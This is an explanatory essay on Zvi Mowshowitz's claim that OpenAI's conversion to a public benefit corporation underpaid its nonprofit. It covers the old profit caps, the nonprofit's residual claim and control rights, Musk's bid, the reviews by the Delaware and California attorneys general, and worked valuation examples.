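# Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that OpenAI's restructuring expropriated its nonprofit

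## What did OpenAI's nonprofit hold, and what did the company want to change?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charitable nonprofit. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit business and was entitled to any profit left after investors and employees had received a limited return. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace this arrangement with ordinary shares, and a long public argument followed about what the nonprofit would lose and what it should get in exchange. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a Substack newsletter on AI, took one of the harshest positions, titling his October 2025 post on the deal *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. OpenAI had revised its plan by then, and it closed the deal that month with the nonprofit holding about a quarter of the shares.

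Whether the restructuring expropriated the nonprofit depends on what the nonprofit held beforehand. That was more complicated than the usual shorthand, "profits capped at 100 times", implies.

### A charity with a business underneath

The charity is OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware corporation ("the nonprofit"). Its directors must serve its legal purpose, roughly as a company's directors must serve its shareholders. Sources give two wordings of that purpose. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that the Delaware certificate commits the corporation to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, with the results to benefit the public. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes a purpose of ensuring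 that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. OpenAI (2024) dates a rewording of its mission to 2019, which may account for the difference. The wording matters because a charity that exists to fund AI research can defend almost any deal that brings in research money, while one that exists to ensure AGI benefits everyone has to show that the deal serves that aim.

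The founders hoped for $1 billion in donations. By 2019 they had about $130 million, by Chan Loui's account; OpenAI's own figure is $137 million in cash, plus computing credits from cloud companies. OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost roughly $10 billion, so it set up OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could take investors' money and pay them a return. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The partnership raised a little over $100 million in its first round. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in the partnership's operating subsidiary.

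It is normal for a charity to own a business. Chan Loui gives the example of a spaghetti factory that pays taxes and sends the rest of its profit to its charitable parent. But the parent usually owns all or nearly all of the business. At OpenAI, outside investment grew far larger than the nonprofit's own assets. The nonprofit reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, and by late 2024 investors valued the business at $157 billion.

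### The five protections

Chan Loui lists five features that OpenAI built into its structure to keep investors from displacing its purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Congress much the same list in May 2023.

The nonprofit had full control of the business. It owned the general partner, the entity with legal authority to manage everything below it. The nonprofit's board could therefore replace the management or hold back a product, and it had no obligation to make a profit. Investors signed paperwork accepting that the mission came ahead of their returns. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

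The board's legal duty was to the mission, so a director who favored investors at the mission's expense would be breaking that duty.

A majority of directors also had to be independent, which OpenAI defined as holding no equity in the business. Only directors without a stake could vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. This definition is narrow. Altman held no equity but ran the company, and Chan Loui agreed with her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that it would be hard to call him independent in the ordinary sense.

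These powers looked stronger on paper than they proved in use. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, and within days he was back. Employees, many of whom had a financial interest in the business, had threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer changed the board's thinking about how to serve the mission, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. (The trial was the one in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose.)

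The first of the remaining two protections was a cap on what investors and employees could earn, with the excess going to the nonprofit. The second was that investors' rights ended at AGI. Once OpenAI had built it, Microsoft and the other investors would have no claim on the profits or intellectual property from it, and the nonprofit's board would decide when that point had come. The definition of AGI therefore mattered financially, since Microsoft would gain from delaying the declaration as long as possible and the nonprofit would gain from making it immediately. It is unclear how much of this protection survived the later deals. Musk's attorney Steven Molo said at the trial that Microsoft's 2023 agreement had widened its access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. If he read the agreement correctly, OpenAI had already traded away part of that protection before it proposed any restructuring.

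### How the profit cap worked

The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times the money they put in. The University of Michigan invested $20 million, and its target payout was $2 billion, according to a court exhibit described in The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*. Once every investor and employee had reached their cap, all further profit would go to the nonprofit. This right to the remaining profit is called the residual claim, and most of the later argument about theft depends on what it was worth.

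Chan Loui illustrated the cap with Microsoft. A 100-times return on $10 billion is $1 trillion, so the nonprofit might receive none of its residual until OpenAI had paid out more than any company ever had. But Microsoft's multiple was lower than 100. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would negotiate the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the 100-times round. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. The actual number came out at the trial, in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023. They set a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times, as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

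That greatly lowers the amount OpenAI had to earn before every capped claim was paid off. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put that amount at $275 billion under the 2023 terms. About $6 billion of it would go to the nonprofit as a fixed return on the intellectual property it had contributed. If OpenAI eventually distributed $200 billion, the nonprofit would get at most that $6 billion. If OpenAI distributed $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get the $6 billion plus everything above $275 billion, for a total of about $731 billion, or 73 percent of the distribution.

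However, the caps were set to rise over time. From 2025, Microsoft's target was to increase by 20 percent a year, plus an inflation adjustment, until OpenAI had paid it. Before inflation, four increases would raise the target from $92 billion to $191 billion, and ten would raise it to $570 billion. Every added dollar would come out of the residual left for the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's position depended on how soon OpenAI made its money as well as how much it made. If OpenAI spent a decade reinvesting everything in data centers, it could have become enormously valuable while the threshold for paying the nonprofit kept rising. Later investors would also have added their own claims.

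Even so, such a claim can be worth a great deal while it pays nothing. Wiblin illustrated this with deliberately extreme numbers, supposing that the nonprofit collects only above some high threshold. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, below the threshold, the claim would be worth about zero. If it had a 99 percent chance of making nothing and a 1 percent chance of making $100 trillion, the claim would be worth about $1 trillion, because nearly all of the $100 trillion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's 2019 forecast resembled the second case. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

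### What the law asks of a charity that sells

Under American charity law, directors cannot give such a claim away. Even if the board dissolved the nonprofit or rewrote its purposes, its existing assets would have to stay in charitable use, as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. Delaware courts go further and treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that particular charity's purposes.

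A charity may sell a business it owns if its directors can argue that the proceeds will serve its purpose better than the business did. But it may not sell the business for less than it is worth. According to *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, this rule prevents anyone with a friendly board from looting a charity. Directors who accept an unfairly low price breach their duty to the charity's mission.

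Fair value ordinarily means the price that two unconnected parties, each with its own advisers, would agree on (legally, a price negotiated "at arm's length"). OpenAI's nonprofit and its business do not seem to have been unconnected. Altman ran the business and sat on the nonprofit's board. The staff had moved to the business years earlier and held financial interests in it, so only a handful of part-time directors were left to represent the nonprofit. Chan Loui thought Altman could present his case to them but would have to stay out of the discussion and the vote.

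The price had to cover control as well as future profits. Buyers of a controlling stake usually pay a control premium on top of the price of the shares, and Chan Loui and Wiblin mention figures of 20 to 40 percent. Chan Loui says the nonprofit's own lawyers accepted that it should receive one. In the nearest precedents, American nonprofit health organizations became companies, and some of the resulting foundations were large but in hindsight should have received a lot more.

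Not for Private Gain argued that the attorneys general should stop the transfer whatever the price, because no sum of money could advance the nonprofit's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company does. Chan Loui came close to this view in her interview, calling the nonprofit's position "pretty hard to compensate", but she also doubted that the nonprofit could hold on to that position if investors refused to put in more money.

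Humanity as a whole cannot sue over a bad deal, so state attorneys general enforce these duties on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general oversees OpenAI's governance because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's protects the charitable assets because OpenAI keeps most of them there. Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, told the federal court hearing Musk's case that she was reviewing whether the conversion impaired the charitable purpose and whether the directors were doing their duty. She said she could ask for changes or seek an injunction. Few others can bring a case. A donor such as Musk can try to sue over his own gift, and an attorney general can, in rare cases, let an interested organization sue. In practice, the decision rested mostly with two elected officials, and *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* describes both offices as reluctant to second-guess a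 board unless the abuse is plain.

### The plan of 2024

The plan became public in September 2024. Hoffman (2024), in *OpenAI, founded as a charity, plans to become a for-profit company*, reported that OpenAI was discussing with investors how to abandon its nonprofit structure, and that Altman would receive between 5 and 7 percent of the new company. Altman later denied the report of a 7 percent stake. The talks were part of a funding round that raised $6.6 billion, on the condition that investors could get their money back if OpenAI did not complete the conversion within two years. Wiblin compared this to holding the business hostage, and asked how any sale under such a deadline could count as arm's length.

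OpenAI set out its own version on December 27, 2024. The business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would no longer control it. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for some of those shares, "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors", and would hire staff to run charitable programs in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI didn't say what percentage the nonprofit would own, but the PBC would "run and control" the business, which meant the nonprofit would hold a minority stake.

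A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI emphasized this requirement, but Not for Private Gain points out that only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and shareholders will mostly want more profit. Chan Loui called a PBC's public goal "aspirational". The nonprofit's directors had to put the mission first, and an attorney general could sue them if they did not.

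Of the five protections, the plan removed the nonprofit's control outright, and with it the duty of whoever ran the business to put the mission first. OpenAI did not say whether the PBC would keep a majority of independent directors. It did not mention the profit caps either, but "ordinary shares" have none, and Chan Loui had already heard that the new investors wanted theirs removed. Fortune (2024) expected the limit on investors' share of the proceeds from AGI to be removed too.

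OpenAI said it wanted the change so that it could raise more capital. In 2019 it had guessed that it would need $10 billion, but five years later its large competitors were spending hundreds of billions. It wrote that investors were willing to back it, but at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The claim is plausible, and Chan Loui and Wiblin both accepted that OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had relied on donations. It is less clear that nobody would have invested on the old terms. Wiblin wondered whether SoftBank or some other group might still have paid for a capped return, and thought the California attorney general should ask. Chan Loui inferred from the investors' demands that they thought OpenAI might earn enough to hit the cap, since a cap they never expected to reach would cost them nothing and they would hardly have fought it. That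 inference bears directly on what the nonprofit was being asked to give up.

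## Why did Mowshowitz call the conversion theft, and how much did he think was taken?

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was asking the nonprofit to hand over most of the company's value and take a fraction of it back in shares. The nonprofit owned the residual claim and controlled the business. The residual claim would pay little if OpenAI had an ordinary success and almost everything if it had an extraordinary one, and he thought most of the company's expected value lay in the extraordinary outcomes. Control was also worth money. The payment on offer was worth far less than the two together, and the directors who would accept it for the charity were close to the people who would gain. If that is right, investors and staff got a charity's property without paying for it. The only possible larger theft Mowshowitz could think of was in the events around the dissolution of the USSR.

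### A year of posts

In late September 2024, as reports of the plan came out, Mowshowitz wrote that $150 billion was far too low a valuation for an OpenAI with ordinary shares. A reader asked why it should be worth so much more than its rival Anthropic, then valued at $30–40 billion. A year later, investors had come to agree with Mowshowitz and valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

In his October 2024 post *The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?*, Mowshowitz examined how much was at stake for the nonprofit. By February 2025, he had called a payment of about $40 billion a drastic undervaluation and potentially the largest theft in human history.

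OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, read this as a tacit admission that the original plan had been illegal and "one of the biggest thefts in human history". He still called the new structure acceptable in principle. He conceded that the old one had made OpenAI much harder to invest in, and thought ending the profit caps could be a fair compromise if the nonprofit got fair payment. But he held that most of the net present value of OpenAI's future profits (what they are worth today, allowing for delay and risk) belonged to the nonprofit, so by his reckoning a fair price for its claim would have been a majority of the shares.

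The nonprofit got a 26 percent stake. In October 2025 Mowshowitz compared the deal to a mugging in which the victim talks the mugger down from taking all his money to taking half, then says the exchange "recapitalized" him.

### What OpenAI offered

The first reported figure was a stake of at least 25 percent, worth $37.5 billion. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported a lower one, around $30 billion, with the final price still open. The journalist Garrison Lovely gives both numbers in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. Meanwhile the company was getting more expensive. Investors had valued it at $157 billion in October 2024, and by February the Japanese investment firm SoftBank was discussing an investment at $260 billion. Against that valuation, $40 billion is about 15 percent of the company. (A fixed 25 percent would have been $65 billion, so the comparison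 is only fair if OpenAI had a fixed sum in mind, which is unclear from the reports.)

Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much the nonprofit was owed, and experts who spoke to Transformer for *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* could not say whether it was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. The best clue was a tax filing in which OpenAI stated that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Chan Loui inferred that the nonprofit was probably entitled to at most half of future profits, which would limit its share to $78.5 billion at a $157 billion valuation.

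That inference seems to conflict with Mowshowitz's claim that the nonprofit held most of the profit interests. Both may be right, though, because the nonprofit's share was tiny while investors were still collecting their returns and would rise to 100 percent once they had finished. The tax form covers only current control, so it can't be used to determine the value of the whole schedule of payments.

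The form of payment mattered too. OpenAI was offering shares, and a foundation holding only private-company shares may be unable to sell them for years. Wiblin told Chan Loui on 80,000 Hours that accepting such a deal would seem almost negligent to him. The nonprofit's mission is to influence how AGI arrives, and AGI may arrive before it can sell the shares.

### Musk's bid

On February 10, 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for what the nonprofit owned, and promised to match any higher offer. Altman tweeted "no thank you" and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion.

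Mowshowitz thought Musk had designed the bid to be rejected. He didn't believe Musk's promise to return OpenAI to open models, and he thought releasing the weights of its models would be dangerous anyway. He thought the bid was meant to raise the price, because once a rival had named a sum, OpenAI would have to pay the nonprofit something much closer to its real worth. He compared this to a Harberger tax, under which owners declare the value of their own property, pay tax on that value, and must sell to anyone who offers that amount.

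Chan Loui read the law similarly in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*. She argued that OpenAI had in effect put the nonprofit's interest on the market, so the board had to consider unsolicited offers. It could refuse Musk's offer if it doubted he had the money or thought the sale would harm the mission, but it would need reasons. She thought $97.4 billion might be a good price if the company was worth $156 billion, but wasn't sure it was high enough if the company was worth $260 billion.

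Mowshowitz took the bid as confirmation that $40 billion was far too low, but his own account of Musk's motives makes it weaker evidence than that. Musk owned a competing AI company and was already suing OpenAI, and someone who expects a refusal can name a large number with little risk. His promise to match other bids makes the offer somewhat more credible. Still, the bid was one buyer's price for the profits and the control together, and Musk had unusual reasons to want both.

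Altman's tweet was also a problem because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board. By October 2025, Mowshowitz described that board as "essentially captured by Altman", and noted that the same people sat on the new company's board and had approved the deal unanimously. In May he had thought the directors were very friendly to Altman but respectable enough to have limits. A reader replied that they had been on course to approve the original plan.

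Chan Loui also told Transformer that the board was commonly seen as friendly to Altman, and that the people who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose were gone. However, she believed that the newer directors had no financial stake in the business, and she knew that the nonprofit had its own good lawyers. She was less sure that it had its own valuation experts. Goldman Sachs was advising OpenAI as a whole, mostly in negotiations with Microsoft. This evidence better supports the claim that the board's independence was weak than the claim that the board had been captured.

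### The price of control

The control premium is usually 20 to 30 percent and sometimes as much as 70 percent, according to Obsolete. Lovely applied those rates to the $300 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking and got $60 billion to $210 billion for control alone. This is a generous method. Chan Loui understood the premium as an addition to the price of each share, so a 30 percent premium on a $40 billion stake would add only $12 billion.

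But the usual premiums for control come from ordinary companies. Wiblin imagined an auction in which Google, Microsoft and the world's governments could all bid for control of OpenAI, and expected a much higher premium than for a furniture company. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Lovely that if AGI were five years away, control might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money".

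Lawyers disagreed about whether anyone had to pay for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that the law doesn't require a separate payment for it. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost. The dispute mattered less once OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in formal control, and Mowshowitz left control out of his October 2025 estimate.

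### Where the $272 billion comes from

For that estimate, he used $272 billion as the amount OpenAI would have to earn before the residual claim started paying, a figure he credited to the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine. Levine, who had been more tentative, took the order of payments from the Wall Street Journal in Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024). The earliest investors would get the first $194 million. Microsoft would get 75 percent of the next $17.3 billion, enough to recover about $13 billion. After that, Microsoft would get 49 percent, employees 41 percent, other investors 8 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent, until Microsoft reached its cap. The nonprofit would get everything beyond that.

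Levine didn't know what the cap was, so he assumed it was ten times Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment, or $137.5 billion. After receiving $13 billion, Microsoft would need another $124.5 billion to reach the cap. At 49 cents of each dollar of profit, OpenAI would have to earn another $254 billion, bringing its total profit to about $272 billion.

Levine guessed the wrong multiple for Microsoft, which was really closer to seven, but his number was nearly the same as Schizer's figure of $275 billion for all the capped claims under the 2023 terms. The threshold was going to rise, however, because Microsoft's target was due to increase every year from 2025 and new investors kept arriving. Mowshowitz thought Levine's number was too low.

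Levine also pointed out that higher expected profits would mean a smaller percentage for Microsoft. OpenAI's bankers therefore had a reason to tell Microsoft that profits would be astronomical. If they were right, the nonprofit's claim was worth nearly the whole company.

### A worked example

In a simplified model, the old terms give the first $272 billion to the capped claims and everything after that to the nonprofit, while the new terms give the nonprofit 26 percent of every dollar. This leaves out timing, dilution by new investors, the warrant in the 2025 deal, and control.

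| OpenAI's total profits | Nonprofit, old terms | Nonprofit, 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $1,300 billion |

The nonprofit is better off with the shares if OpenAI makes less than about $368 billion, but it has lost $468 billion if OpenAI makes $1 trillion.

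Nobody knows which row will come true, so the comparison depends on the probabilities. If profits will be either $200 billion or $5 trillion, the old terms are worth more on average when the larger outcome has a probability above about 1.5 percent. This result barely depends on Levine's guess. Raising the threshold from $272 billion to $1 trillion, a figure that also came up in Wiblin's conversation with Chan Loui, increases the required probability only to 1.9 percent. Anyone who cares only about the average number of dollars should prefer the old claim if they give OpenAI even a small chance of earning trillions.

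### Over $250 billion, or over $500 billion?

Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion, with "a plausible case" for more than $500 billion, and left the full calculation to others. His original version mistakenly treated OpenAI's $500 billion valuation as excluding the nonprofit's share, which would have made its new 26 percent stake worth $175 billion. He then apologized and published a correction saying that the $500 billion covered the whole company, which made the stake worth $130 billion, but he did not change his estimates of the loss.

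The correction matters more for the higher estimate. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion and the nonprofit kept $130 billion, the nonprofit cannot have lost more than $370 billion, even if it had previously owned all of OpenAI. A loss of $500 billion is possible only if OpenAI was worth much more than its investors were paying. Mowshowitz believed it was, and pointed to talk of a stock market listing at $1 trillion.

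The lower estimate is possible at the investors' price, but only if OpenAI was unlikely to succeed. If it was certain to make exactly $500 billion, the nonprofit's old claim was worth $228 billion and the loss was $98 billion. A 10 percent chance of making $5 trillion, with nothing otherwise, would give the company the same average value. But the capped investors would collect their $272 billion only one time in ten, so their claims would be worth $27 billion, the nonprofit's would be worth $473 billion, and the loss would be $343 billion. In all-or-nothing cases like this, the loss exceeds $250 billion when the chance of success is below about 44 percent. With a $1 trillion threshold, the chance would have to be below 12 percent. So "over $250 billion" is defensible, but it depends heavily on terms Mowshowitz couldn't see.

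Another of his calculations is wrong. OpenAI had said that Microsoft's stake was 32.5 percent before its recent funding rounds and 27 percent after the deal. Mowshowitz assumed that the 32.5 percent figure excluded the nonprofit's stake, calculated that Microsoft's share should have shrunk to 24 percent, and suspected that Microsoft had been given the extra 3 points at the nonprofit's expense. But the figure excluded the new investors, whose arrival is enough to explain the fall to 27 percent.

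A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected more generally that investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion because they expected the conversion. Under the old rules OpenAI would have been worth less, and the nonprofit can't have lost value that only the conversion created. *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* likewise explains how a conversion could leave both sides richer. In the example above, if OpenAI would have made $1 trillion under the old terms, it must make $2.8 trillion under the new ones before the nonprofit's 26 percent matches what it gave up. Wiblin thought the nonprofit should get the benefit of the higher valuation anyway.

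Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI could have raised the money without giving so much away, by selling uncapped shares to new investors and leaving the caps on existing ones. Levine had noted that OpenAI could become a for-profit company without converting Microsoft's claim, but he thought this would be messy because every new investor would first have to work out what Microsoft was owed.

### Can anyone steal profits that don't exist yet?

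Another reader called the stolen property "funny-money" because it was a share of enormous projected income that hasn't happened, but the same is true of everyone's stake in OpenAI. The company was losing billions of dollars a year, and investors were paying for the same future profits that the nonprofit had a claim on. If those profits could make Microsoft's stake worth $135 billion, the nonprofit could also lose something of value when its claim on them was reduced.

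The objection is stronger against particular forecasts. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, used models to estimate the worldwide value of AGI at between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. Lovely used Korinek's assumptions to derive a value for OpenAI of $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would get less than 1 percent of that and the nonprofit nearly all of it. Mowshowitz quoted the calculation and called it "deeply silly", partly because each extra dollar of profit is worth less than the one before.

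He kept the narrower claim that most of the money OpenAI makes, across all its possible futures, is profit beyond the first $1 trillion. He didn't argue for this, and it isn't obvious. For a company worth $500 billion that will either succeed or end up worthless, it holds only if success means more than $2 trillion and has less than a one in four chance. Many people who think OpenAI is a good investment would not describe it that way. But he doesn't need the claim to be true, because in the worked example the nonprofit starts losing at $368 billion.

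His remark about diminishing returns is a bigger problem for his argument, because it applies to charities too. Wiblin observed that foundations trying to influence AI have found it hard to give away more than a few billion dollars. A nonprofit that could do a lot with its first $50 billion and much less with its fourth trillion might sensibly give up some of the upside for money it would also receive if OpenAI were merely successful. That would justify accepting less than the claim was worth on average. How much less depends on what the nonprofit could do with the money, which Mowshowitz's estimates don't include.

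## What did the attorneys general do, and what did the nonprofit end up with?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have taken OpenAI to court over the price, but neither did. After reviews that lasted more than a year, both agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and in return OpenAI made a long list of promises, nearly all about control of the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with 26 percent of the shares, a warrant for more, and the right to choose the company's directors.

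### From the first inquiry to the deal

Jennings opened Delaware's review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the conversion. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said his investigation had taken a year and a half. If that figure is exact, the investigation began in spring 2024, months before the plan became public.

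On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. *Not for Private Gain*, which focused on control, appeared the same month. On May 5 OpenAI dropped the idea of ending the nonprofit's control. Jennings attributed this to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Campaigners also claim some credit, as Bracy (2026) does in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. According to the dates Bonta gave, though, his office was already working on the matter a year before the petition.

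The reversal did not settle how much the nonprofit would receive. Ten days later OpenAI answered the petition in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which said the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. OpenAI gave no minimum until September, when it announced that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. At a valuation of $500 billion, $100 billion is 20 percent of the company.

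OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27. The next day, both attorneys general announced their decisions and OpenAI announced that the deal was complete.

### Did anyone rule that the price was fair?

No court approved the recapitalization. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", which is a conditional decision not to sue. Bonta agreed not to object in a contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), relying on OpenAI's representation that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. A later paragraph says he relied "solely" on what OpenAI had told him. At least in the contract, then, California took OpenAI's word on whether the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, the question Mowshowitz cares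 about most.

Renny Hwang, who signed on the nonprofit's behalf, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the company that runs the business. So a lawyer for the business gave the assurance that the nonprofit had received a fair deal from the business. That isn't what people usually mean by arm's length, though the nonprofit's board also had to approve the deal, and none of this shows that the price was wrong.

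Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who worked on Not for Private Gain, has said that the attorneys general hired their own financial advisers. Jennings hired Moelis. The evidence is weaker for California, because the memorandum refers twice to Bonta's "advisors" without naming them or specifying what they advised on.

Delaware's decision is therefore the better evidence that the price was acceptable. Jennings listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her three main concerns, and she had a bank, Moelis, to help her judge it. But her announcement contains no valuation and no conclusion from Moelis, and none of the eight commitments it lists concerns the size of the stake. The 26 percent figure doesn't appear in California's memorandum either. Outsiders can infer that Jennings found the price acceptable, but they can't check her reasons.

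Neither decision permanently settles the matter. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, and he reserved all his rights. But the deal becomes harder to undo as more investors buy ordinary shares.

### The money

OpenAI valued the nonprofit's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27 percent, or $135 billion, which leaves 47 percent for employees and other investors. All of them now hold ordinary shares, and the profit caps are gone.

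The nonprofit ended up with a percentage close to the first one the press had reported, which was an achievement because new investors had diluted everyone in the meantime. The original plan would have taken away the nonprofit's control in exchange for roughly that stake, but the final plan let it keep control.

The warrant is harder to value. It gives the nonprofit "significant additional equity" if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires growth of about 17 percent a year and would make the company worth over $5 trillion even if it never issued another share. OpenAI doesn't give the number of shares in its description, and "after 15 years" could mean that the nonprofit has to wait until 2040 even if the price reaches that level sooner.

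In principle, a warrant is a sensible replacement for a residual claim if it is large enough, because both pay off when the company does extraordinarily well. In the simplified model used earlier, the old terms gave the nonprofit about 95 percent of $5 trillion in profits. To match that, the warrant would have to more than triple the nonprofit's stake. Mowshowitz also doubted that anyone would honor the warrant, because the nonprofit had already lost its previous claim on the upside.

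One clear advantage of the new shares over the old claim is that the nonprofit may be able to use them soon. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, made this argument for the deal in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), writing that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit promptly pledged $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning work to help society withstand the risks of AI. Mowshowitz called this real money if the nonprofit spent it quickly, but worth much less if it became an endowment. He thought curing diseases was a good cause but not the nonprofit's mission, and he expected a lot of the money to return to OpenAI as payment for its services.

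### What Microsoft got

Mowshowitz suspected that Microsoft's 27 percent stake included about three percentage points taken from the nonprofit. Microsoft's earlier figure of 32.5 percent left out the new investors, and including them more likely explains the 27 percent. This can be checked using the size of their funding rounds.

Investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, then agreed to put in $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion in the spring of 2025. If they received shares in proportion to their money, the first round reduced everyone else's stake by 4.2 percent and the second by 13.3 percent. Applying both reductions to 32.5 percent gives 27.0 percent, so dilution accounts for all the missing percentage points.

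A better complaint is that the restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's claim. Microsoft's new shares were worth $135 billion on the first day, well above its 2023 target of $92 billion. Mowshowitz's broader point, that existing investors gained a great deal when the caps were removed, holds despite the mistake in his arithmetic.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts and its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware designs, and it dropped any objection to the conversion. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft's concessions help the nonprofit only indirectly, through its 26 percent stake in OpenAI.

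In the Microsoft deal, the nonprofit's board also lost the final say on when OpenAI has built AGI, a loss the percentages don't reflect. An independent panel now has to verify any declaration that it has, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI has arrived. Microsoft had probably won part of this already in 2023.

### Control on paper

The nonprofit's power over the PBC comes from special shares called Class N. As long as it holds them, only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, though both states' texts leave open whether anyone else can. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, to sell the company or its material assets, or to issue more Class N shares. Because these rights are separate from the 26 percent, the nonprofit could sell its whole financial stake and still choose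 the PBC's board, as Bracy points out. The nonprofit's own board could also vote to give up the Class N shares, and Mowshowitz wondered what would happen if Altman wanted that.

On safety and security, PBC directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than ordinary PBC law. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director but can attend all PBC board meetings.

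The nonprofit can use the PBC's staff, research and models without paying for them, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI also promised that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

California's attorney general must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights, or a move out of the state. The attorney general can use that time to hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, and decide whether to go to court, but the notice requirement doesn't include the power to veto the change.

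Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with these terms, which he thought placed real constraints on OpenAI and were about as good as anyone could hope for once it had decided to become a PBC. He would have liked the nonprofit to have the power to hire and fire the chief executive, because replacing the PBC's board first takes time the nonprofit might not have. He thought the terms would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits if OpenAI kept to their spirit. But he was "deeply disappointed" that both attorneys general had accepted the payment, and he worried that a charity that gives up its financial rights tends to lose its control rights later.

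The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, was less impressed by the control terms. It noted that the mission-only rule covers only "safety and security issues". OpenAI could classify pricing, partnerships, computing budgets and release dates as ordinary business, and shareholders' interests would then count in most of its decisions. California's memorandum has no definition that would prevent this.

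Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That is a little unfair to the board that fired Altman in 2023, but the firing lasted only days even though the directors had the legal power to uphold it. Weissman therefore has reason to doubt that more legal powers will help.

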